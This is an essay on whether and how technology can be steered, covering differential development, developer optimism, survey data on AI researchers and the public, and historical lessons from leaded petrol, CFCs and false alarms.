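The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that a design can settle a political question without anyone passing a law. His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, built under Robert Moses, the official who controlled much of New York's public building. Some left only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from places such as Jones Beach.

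The German sociologist Bernward Joerges challenged the story in 1999. He pointed out that New York already banned buses from its parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off, and that people could reach the beach by other roads. Caro's source, Moses's aide Sidney Shapiro, had in effect answered the first point when he said Moses knew that a later government could change a law much more easily than it could rebuild a bridge. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged about 108 inches, against more than 120 on two comparable parkways north of the city. This makes the motive more believable, but it doesn't show that the bridges kept many people from the beach.

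One of Winner's better examples is Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, which in the 1880s installed moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. According to Winner, McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised the union, and he stopped using the machines after three years, when the union was gone.

Winner thought a design could be political without anyone plotting to make it so. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical harvester that made tomatoes cheaper to pick, but the machine cost so much that only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. No one seems to have intended this, but it happened because the researchers had worked on the problem as large growers saw it.

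### Differential technological development

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom applied the idea of steering technology to catastrophes. He proposed differential technological development, which aims for protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could ban a technology permanently. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he conjectured that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. But they can still influence the order in which those capabilities arrive. For example, a vaccine may save millions more people if it arrives a year before an engineered virus rather than a year after.

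Bostrom's proposal complicates the view that direction matters more than speed, because changing the order of two inventions means speeding up or slowing down the development of one relative to the other. Speed also mattered to the weavers. If power looms had spread over eighty years instead of thirty, many weavers could have kept working at the handloom for the rest of their working lives and sent their children into other trades.

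Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made the idea more practical in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) by listing three kinds of technology that funders should favour. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a reactor. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal power. The philosopher Toby Ord has also argued for favouring some kinds of progress over others.

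Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, built a programme around defence in his essay "My Techno-Optimism" (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive, though also for decentralised and democratic. He wants builders to make it easier to protect people than to attack them, through things such as air filters, early detection of epidemics, software that mathematicians have proved correct, and ways for readers to flag false claims. His argument is partly about freedom, since he thinks frightened people turn to a strong ruler when attack is easy but can manage without one when defence is easy, as he believes the Swiss did in their mountains. In a 2025 sequel, he added legal liability for AI and a way to cut the world's computing power in an emergency, a form of pacing.

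### Sorting a program that finds software flaws

Applying any of these schemes means deciding which technologies are dangerous and which are protective, but some can be both. For example, software owners can use a program that searches for security flaws to find and fix them, and attackers can use the same program to break in.

Suppose that a piece of software has ten flaws. Its owner and an attacker search it separately with the same tool, which has a chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and the owner fixes whatever she finds. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one flaw that she missed:

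chance of a break-in = 1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10

If attackers and owners both use a tool that finds 5% of software flaws, the chance of a break-in is 39%. The chance rises to 94% if the tool finds half of the flaws, but falls to 9% if it finds 99% of them. The tool therefore helps attackers while it is mediocre and owners once it is very good. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019. It means that nobody can classify the tool as favoring attackers or owners without forecasting how good it will become. Slowing its development partway, out of caution, could leave everyone at the most dangerous point.

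The model also makes owners look safer than they are, because it assumes that they fix flaws at once. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The attack succeeded because many organisations had not installed the fix, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have helped them.

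So whether the tool counts as good or bad depends on how capable it becomes, who gets it first and how quickly people fix the flaws it finds. Its developers can influence the last two. They could give the tool to the maintainers of important software some months before anyone else, and pay for installing fixes as well as finding flaws. This is differential development within a single product, and it seems more workable than labelling the product good or bad.

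### Objections and replies

Many tools are hard to classify for the same reason, and even purely defensive ones can help an attacker. A state planning a biological attack could vaccinate its own soldiers first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike. Buterin can reply that his best examples favour defence much more strongly, since it is difficult to hurt anyone with an air filter. His programme is strongest for such technologies, but they are a small part of what people build.

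Critics also say that nobody can predict innovation well enough to steer it. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* calls innovation complex and emergent, and notes that an earlier generation of supposedly enlightened planners blocked the growth of nuclear power. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economist Noah Smith was not convinced that innovation needs steering away from automation.

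Government attempts to steer technology have had mixed results. From 2000, Germany guaranteed a high price for solar power, which was still very expensive. Manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and the price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. The United States required oil companies to blend biofuel, mostly ethanol from maize, into petrol, partly to reduce emissions. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this ethanol was probably at least 24% worse for the climate than petrol, because farmers ploughed up more land to grow the maize. Other researchers dispute the figure. Both governments were trying to make energy cleaner, and it would have been hard to predict which would succeed.

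Defenders of steering reply that governments cannot avoid it. Taxes, patents, research grants and army contracts already favour some inventions over others, so governments that do not steer technology deliberately will still steer it by accident. This is a good answer to people who think the present direction is natural, but it does not address the concern that planners will make that direction worse. The ethanol case suggests that planners should start with measures they can reverse.

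Steering technology requires someone to have the power to choose which technologies to develop, and they may abuse it. The magazine Reason warns against rulers who would "optimize" progress from comfortable chairs. But a small group already makes many of these choices. According to Chesterman, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022. Governments are not obviously more representative, since a United Nations body found that seven rich countries had joined all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. Buterin tries to avoid the problem by spreading the decisions among many funders and users. That makes abuse less likely but also makes it harder to stop any technology, and differential development requires slowing some technologies as well as speeding up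 others. Caprettini finds Acemoglu and Johnson's policy proposals too brief to judge.

### What builders should say before they start

Individual builders can act on this view without waiting for a planner. Before starting work, they can write down what benefit they expect, who will receive it, and what finding would make them stop. A company making the flaw-finding program might write that it expects fewer successful attacks on hospitals within two years, that patients and hospital staff will benefit, and that it will withdraw the program if test attackers break in faster than hospitals can install fixes. "Making the world more secure" would be too vague a goal, because no result could show that the program had failed to meet it.

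Some evidence from medicine suggests that such statements matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After that, researchers had to register in advance the measure they would judge a treatment by, and only 2 of 25 trials found a significant benefit. Other things also changed, including the treatments that patients in the comparison groups received, but some of the earlier successes seem to have come from choosing the measure after seeing the results.

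A stopping condition can save lives even when everyone involved is sincere. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and judged the drugs by that effect. Researchers then ran a trial that tracked deaths. In 1989 its monitoring board halted the use of two of the drugs because patients taking them were dying more than twice as often as those on a placebo. The board did not work for the drugs' manufacturers. A software company's stopping condition would similarly be more useful if someone outside the company decided when it had been met.

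This demand suits products better than basic research, where, as Vannevar Bush argued, scientists often can't say what use a discovery will have. Builders may also find a use they never expected. Pfizer first tested sildenafil as a treatment for chest pain. It did poorly, but some of the men in the trials reported erections. Pfizer ran new trials for that use before it began selling the drug as Viagra in 1998.

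## Evidence on how developers judge their own work

Asking builders to write down their predictions makes the most sense if they tend to judge their own work too kindly. Critics of the industry usually assume that they do. Hill suspected that technology executives start with enthusiasm and find the reasoning later, but he left it to psychologists to explain the enthusiasm. Psychologists have mostly studied whether liking a thing changes how useful and how dangerous people think it is, which is a slightly different question. It probably does, but they have rarely tested people who build the things they are judging.

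### The affect heuristic

People tend to think that useful technologies are safe and that dangerous ones are not much use. Yet the dangerous products still on sale should mostly be useful, because governments usually ban those that are both dangerous and useless. One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental short cut in which people judge both how useful and how dangerous a thing is from their general feeling about it.

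Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this explanation with two experiments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and roller blades. About half of them had only five seconds for each rating, which left little time for anything but a gut feeling. If one feeling drives both ratings, the hurried students' ratings should show a stronger inverse relationship between risk and benefit. The average correlation between a student's two sets of ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The difference was close to statistically significant but fell short, so the first experiment is weak evidence by itself.

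In the second experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and then rated them again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. One passage described the good safety record of nuclear power without mentioning its benefits. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61, but they also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

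Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The passages moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 American and British adults. Reading that a technology was risky lowered people's ratings of its benefit by about 1 point out of 10, and reading that it was safe raised them by 0.7. Reading that it was very beneficial lowered their ratings of its risk by 0.6. But reading that it had little benefit did not make it seem riskier, although the theory predicts that it would. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may realise that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

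The effect of hearing about benefits matters most for developers, who hear about the benefits of their product all the time. In the experiment, a single paragraph made a technology seem slightly safer. Years of enthusiastic meetings might have a larger effect, or a developer's detailed knowledge might cancel it. We can't tell from this experiment, because the volunteers had neither the years of meetings nor the detailed knowledge.

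Feelings also may not be the cause of the effect. Someone who reads that nuclear plants are safe might infer that competent people run them, and therefore that the plants produce plenty of electricity. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither their study nor the original one rules out this kind of explanation.

"The Affect Heuristic", by Paul Slovic and colleagues (2002), describes a survey in which British toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemicals from bad to good. They then judged the risk from exposure to each one at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. All of these risks should have been tiny, yet despite their training, 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to judge the risk to be higher for chemicals they disliked. The toxicologists had not invented the chemicals and had no reason to be proud of them, so the survey is only indirect evidence of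 how developers judge their own work.

In an experiment closer to a builder's position, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) asked volunteers to fold origami and then bid for what they had made. The makers offered about 23 cents on average, while other people offered about 5 cents for the same objects. The makers also expected others to share their high opinion. Folding origami is very different from a career in AI, and overvaluing the result harms nobody, but developers are probably not immune to a bias that appears after a few minutes of folding paper.

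### What researchers write about their work

"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research", by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues (2022), examined how AI researchers described the value of their work in 100 highly cited papers. The papers came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only about 15% justified the project by explaining how it met a social need, and about 1% discussed how it might do harm. The qualities researchers claimed most often for their work included performance, generality, efficiency and novelty.

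This gives critics some support. If few researchers mentioned a social need while doing the work, a company that later cites one may have found it after the work was done. But conference papers are short technical documents for specialists, and reviewers at the time seldom asked what the work was for. Many of these researchers were also doing the kind of exploratory work that Vannevar Bush wanted governments to fund without asking for a practical purpose.

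In 2020, the NeurIPS conference began requiring every author to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) analysed 300 of these statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022), who collected all the conference's statements, concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. By then NeurIPS had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

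More recent papers state many concerns. Antonia Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,580 of them from research papers on language technology. However, conferences in that field now encourage authors to discuss ethics, so it is hard to know how many authors were worried and how many were following the instructions.

Asking researchers directly avoids this problem. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers online. The first results appeared in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), and a fuller analysis followed in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only 1.4% said that nothing did. Researchers' silence in the papers Birhane studied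 therefore probably had more to do with what people put in papers than with a lack of worry, although the UCL team surveyed different people several years later.

Nearly a quarter of the researchers' answers about their worries mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are all things other people do with AI. Fewer mentioned problems closer to their own work, such as hype (5%), the concentration of power (4%) or the profit motive (3%). A researcher can worry about criminals using AI without having any doubts about her own project. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar point, but they were surprised to find that two thirds of the researchers thought the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

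### What experts and the public expect

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, made the best-known comparison of AI experts with the general public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys from the second half of 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults, recruited by random sampling of addresses, and 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences.

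| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
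| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public has not become more enthusiastic since. When Pew asked American adults again in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found mixed views, much as it had in 2022. Neither survey included experts, so we don't know whether experts have remained hopeful over the past two years.

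The UCL team compared the researchers it surveyed with people in Britain, using questions from a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, citing an article in *Nature*, gives the share who saw more benefits than risks as 54% of researchers and 13% of the public. If those figures are right, most of the 57% thought the benefits and risks were evenly balanced. Fewer than 1% of researchers chose the statement "I don't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives", compared with 36% of the public.

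The public and the researchers agreed much more about harms. Both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while researchers ranked less social contact fourth.

Neither sample of experts is representative. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody has reliable figures for the whole profession, and it says the results describe only the people who replied. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors and analysed responses from 4,260 of them, about 4%. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, were probably more likely to finish it.

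### Why experts are more hopeful

Experts may be more hopeful about AI because they know more about it. The UCL team found that many researchers assume the public would worry less if it understood AI better. Some of the Pew results seem to support this explanation. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), and only about one in ten expected AI to be good for elections. If experts were hopeful only because they liked AI, they would have been more optimistic about both.

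But differences in knowledge can't easily explain the disagreements among experts. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. That 27-point gap is more than half the size of the gap between experts and the public. Men and women may work in different parts of the field, but the men are unlikely to know that much more about AI.

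Self-selection probably explains much of developers' optimism. People who expect a technology to do good are more likely to spend their careers on it. Their optimism would then have come before the work, and the work need not have distorted their judgement. The optimism could still be wrong, and a field of people who were hopeful when they joined will have few members who challenge its shared assumptions.

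The influence of pay is easier to investigate, because some experts work for companies and others for universities. In the Pew survey, 60% of academics had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in the private sector. The UCL team found that company researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much.

On other questions, though, a researcher's employer made little difference. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share who named existential risk as their main worry, about 3%, was similar in universities and companies. The question allowed only one main worry, so this figure doesn't measure how many take the risk seriously. Even on training data, where companies have a financial interest, 43% of industry researchers wanted AI companies to get explicit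 permission from creators, compared with 47% of academics. Many professors also have a financial interest, since they consult for AI companies or hope their students will find jobs there. So pay seems to affect researchers' views of the companies more than their views of the technology.

That leaves bias of the kind Finucane studied. If experts' liking for AI shaped their judgements, they should see both more benefit and less risk than the public does. They clearly see more benefit, but the evidence on risk is mixed. Experts were less worried than the public about jobs and the loss of human connection, but just as worried about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) found that American AI scientists saw more benefit than the public but similar levels of risk. In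 later work by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O’Donovan and colleagues, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public. People who relied only on a general feeling about AI would rarely report both.

Some researchers in the UCL survey think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is inevitable. According to Tech Brew (2025), they were more likely than the other researchers to want fast development and to see more benefits than risks. But they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% did, compared with 1% of the others). Perhaps they expect AI to be more powerful, which would raise both their hopes and their fears.

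The affect heuristic may also distort the public's judgement. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, reports that people had a worse opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. People who dislike a technology's makers may underrate its benefits. If the 36% of Britons who ruled out any positive effect meant it literally, they were almost certainly wrong. Because the public isn't a neutral standard, we can't use the gap between the two groups to measure how biased the experts are.

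### Insiders who object

Many people inside the AI industry object to how it is developing, which suggests that people can work on AI and still see its dangers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he seems to have given up money to leave.

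These people are hard to dismiss as uninformed outsiders, and they had more to lose by speaking than most critics do. They also show that people can be interested in the work and still see its risks. But we can't infer from either case what a typical developer thinks. Most of the many thousands of people employed by the leading AI companies did not sign, and we can't tell whether they disagreed, feared for their jobs or never got round to it. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly may also expect it to bring enormous benefits in the end.

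Resignations can also shift the average opinion inside a company. If the most worried people leave, it becomes more favourable even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 20 people in a team of 100 think the work is too dangerous. If half of them resign, the share of worried people falls from 20% to 11%, and a survey of the remaining staff would seem to show growing confidence. Self-selection therefore happens when people leave the field as well as when they join it.

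### Scoring developers' forecasts

The surveys cannot show whether developers are too optimistic, because the questions cover vague effects over long periods and nobody has checked the answers against what happened. The questions are also about AI in general, and developers may judge their own projects quite differently. Better evidence would come from asking developers for specific forecasts with dates, then checking whether they were right.

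In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes research by Thomas Åstebro on a Canadian programme that assessed inventions for a fee. Of 411 inventions that received the lowest grade, only five reached the market, and none of them succeeded. Yet almost half of the inventors carried on after the programme told them their idea would fail. The assessors were clearly better than the inventors who persisted at judging whether these inventions would make money.

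In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 19%. The programmers had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing the work they still believed they had saved 20%. They had not made the tools, but they misjudged the tools' effect on their own work. Outsiders did no better, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

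AI experts have sometimes predicted what AI will be able to do better than other forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a probability of 8.6% that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while forecasters with excellent general records gave 2.3%. Both estimates proved far too low when AI reached that standard in July 2025. But people who are good at predicting what AI can do may be poor at predicting whether it will improve anyone's life.

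A study of benefits could ask developers for the probability that, for example, a randomised trial will find by the end of 2028 that their program helps hospitals miss fewer cancers. They would answer similar questions about a rival company's program, and well-informed people with no stake in either company would answer all of them too. When the dates had passed, researchers could calculate

overestimate = average probability forecast − share of the benefits that appeared

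Suppose half of the predicted benefits appear for each company. Developers who gave an average probability of 70% for their own products and 60% for the rival's were too optimistic by 20 percentage points about their own and 10 about the rival's. They were somewhat too hopeful about the technology, and more so about their own version of it. Outsiders who said 35% were too pessimistic by 15 points. A survey would have shown only that the two groups disagreed.

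An average can be right by luck, so researchers should also check whether each group can tell the successes from the failures. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the benefit appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If experts are more hopeful because they know more, they should score better than outsiders.

Separating the other explanations would take more work. To measure self-selection, researchers could survey computer science students before they choose a job and see whether those who later join AI companies were already more hopeful than their classmates. To measure the effect of pay, they could survey employees before and after they sell their shares. To measure attachment, a company could randomly assign new recruits to one of two similar projects, at the same pay, and ask all of them about both projects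 a year later. Recruits might become more confident about their own project because they had learned more about it or because they had grown fond of it. Learning should make their forecasts more accurate, whereas fondness would make them too high.

Companies might be reluctant to allow this, and developers who knew their forecasts would be scored might forecast more carefully than usual. Some of the most important forecasts would also be very hard to score. If a developer says there is a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2040 and none has occurred by then, nobody can tell whether 5% was too high, too low or about right.

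## Whether the record of past technology carries over to powerful AI

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are so hard to check that people on both sides usually argue from history instead. Optimists point out that humanity has survived every machine it has built and now lives longer and in less poverty. They are relying on induction, which means predicting the next case from past ones. Bertrand Russell warned about this in 1912 with the example of a chicken that a farmer has fed every day of its life. The chicken has plenty of evidence that he will feed it again, but because it doesn't know why he feeds it, it can't foresee that he will one day wring its neck.

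### Choosing the past cases

To predict from the past, we have to choose a reference class, the set of earlier cases we treat as similar to the new one. A car insurer might use drivers of the same age in the same area. Powerful AI is harder to place because it is at once an invention, a general-purpose technology like electricity, something that might be able to kill millions of people, and perhaps a competitor more capable than humans.

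The choice can matter more than the data. The French mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a chance from past cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, then

chance that it happens next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

No technology has ended civilisation, so *s* is 0. If we count 1,000 important inventions, the chance that the next one ends civilisation is about 0.1%. If we count only ten general-purpose technologies, it is 8%. If we count only nuclear weapons and engineered germs, because few other inventions could have ended civilisation, it is 25%. The answer changes by a factor of 250 depending on which technologies we count, even though the historical facts are the same. These figures are not sound estimates of the risk from AI, since the rule assumes that we began by thinking every possible chance equally likely.

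Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI risk has no useful reference class, so any percentage given for it is only a personal judgement. They also predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because they think it resembles electricity and computers closely enough to follow the same pattern. The two positions are compatible. Electricity and computers spread only as companies reorganised, so they are good evidence about how long that takes. They are poor evidence about what happens when a machine pursues a goal of its own, since neither technology could do that.

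Forecasters can find support in history for whichever curve they prefer, even when they are predicting only the speed of change. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how to read the history of technology. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 how quickly coal output doubled and came to expect that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Another is Theodore Modis, who in 2005 fitted the growth of the internet to a curve that levels off and expected use to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

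### Rare disasters and missing historians

A good average says little about rare disasters. Suppose that each new invention has a 999 in 1,000 chance of bringing 10 units of benefit, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs 20,000 units. Then

average value of an invention = 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 20,000 ≈ −10

Suppose each invention usually brings a gain of 10 units but has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster so large that, on average, inventions do more harm than good. A society that has made 200 of them still has an 82% chance of never having seen the disaster. If it hasn't, its historians would report a gain from every invention and recommend making more.

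Past records predict some kinds of harm better than others. Road deaths change fairly little from year to year, so a few years' figures predict the next year well. But a single pandemic can kill more people than decades of ordinary outbreaks. Someone who studied influenza from 1900 to 1917 could not have predicted the 1918 pandemic from that data.

The record of past technology can't include the worst disasters, because a civilisation destroyed by its technology leaves no one to record it. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of destroying the civilisation that builds it. About 349 civilisations survive all ten. Some of their historians will conclude from this history that people always worry too much about new technology, but an eleventh technology with the same risk would destroy about 35 of the surviving civilisations.

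Survival may still be some evidence that the risks were low. If the risk from each technology had been 1% instead of 10%, about 904 of the 1,000 would have survived. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely, and then learned that her civilisation had survived, might therefore put the chance that the risk was 1% at 904 / (904 + 349), or 72%. Philosophers disagree about whether she may reason like this. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors will tend to underestimate such risks, because they could not have observed anything except survival. Teruji Thomas has since argued that survival is ordinary evidence and that the record needs no special correction. Even if Thomas is right, she would still be left with a 28% chance that the risk from each technology was 10%.

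Near misses are more informative, because people survive to describe them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by most accounts, a Soviet submarine captain under attack from American practice depth charges wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. A historian who counts only nuclear wars would treat 1962 as a success despite this near miss.

### Midgley's two inventions

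Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed two of the most damaging products of the twentieth century. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Lead was already widely known to be poisonous. In 1924 five workers making the compound at a New Jersey refinery died, some after violent delirium. Midgley told reporters that the compound was safe, washed his hands in it and breathed its fumes, although he had taken time off the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

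At a conference the Surgeon General called in 1925, doctors such as Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. A committee examined 252 workers over several months and found no good grounds for a ban. It also asked for longer, publicly funded studies, but for the next four decades the lead industry paid for most of the research. A 2022 study led by Michael McFarland estimated that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes leaded petrol among its case studies of unheeded warnings.

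In 1928 Midgley's team found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made excellent refrigerants. The gases then in use were poisonous or flammable, and leaks killed people in their homes. CFCs were neither, so they seemed to be the kind of safer substitute that supporters of differential technological development now recommend. An earlier volume of the European Environment Agency series dates the first credible warning to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A careful regulator could have stopped leaded petrol in the 1920s with what doctors already knew, but the science needed to justify stopping CFCs did not exist when they were introduced.

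The CFC story ended fairly well, and optimists often cite it as proof that people can repair their mistakes, but it was also a near miss. Manufacturers had chosen chlorine compounds for reasons that had nothing to do with ozone. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had used bromine compounds instead, he argued, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

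Critics who cite Midgley are choosing their examples as selectively as companies that cite vaccines, so his inventions do not show that technology is usually harmful. They do show that a product can pass every test anyone thinks of and still threaten the whole planet. For a technology with global effects, that possibility matters more than whether past technologies were beneficial on average.

### Social media

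Societies may also fail to learn whether a technology did harm. Facebook opened in 2004, and researchers still disagree about what social media does to young people. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived, by about a fifth as much as it does after losing a job. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that they became slightly happier. But the American National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not establish that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Average effects seem to be small, but they could hide serious harm to a minority.

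Juries have been more willing than scientists to blame the companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps heavily since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its apps were for children. The companies disputed both verdicts, and appeals could change them. A civil jury decides whether a company probably harmed one person or broke a particular law, so these verdicts do not establish how social media affects teenagers in general. The trials also made public internal company documents that researchers had mostly lacked.

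In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as an example of a technology that went worse than most. When a self-driving car hits somebody, people know at once which company to blame, and the company pays for it. They argue that harm from social media is much harder to attribute, so neither markets nor regulators corrected it quickly. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media. This is a good reason not to assume that people will notice when AI goes wrong.

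### Alarms that came to nothing

The record also includes technologies that people feared without good reason. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on in vitro fertilisation, partly because of worries about the health of the children. More than ten million people have since been born through the technique, and the great majority are healthy.

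Restricting a technology can also do harm. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, proposed giving the government a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recounts, courts and officials later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The weak encryption that companies had built for export stayed in use for years, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use it.

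The European Environment Agency's review examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four clearly were false alarms. People often cite this result without describing the method. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, including people from industry, to find cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

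In about a third of the cases, they found the risk was real. For example, critics had said acid rain did little damage to American forests, but a government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had harmed sensitive spruce and fir forests in the mountains of the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In most of the rest, governments had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the precaution had created a new risk. The four cases that met the definition were a warning label on saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to return.

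Two of the four false alarms did not lead to restrictions on a technology. In one, officials planted more maize, and in the other they vaccinated 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. The vaccinations led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute.

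Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. They note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer, which shows how hard it is to clear any substance. If every disputed case proved harmless, there would be about 33 false alarms and 29 real risks. At least one disputed case now looks more likely to be harmless, because a WHO-commissioned review concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

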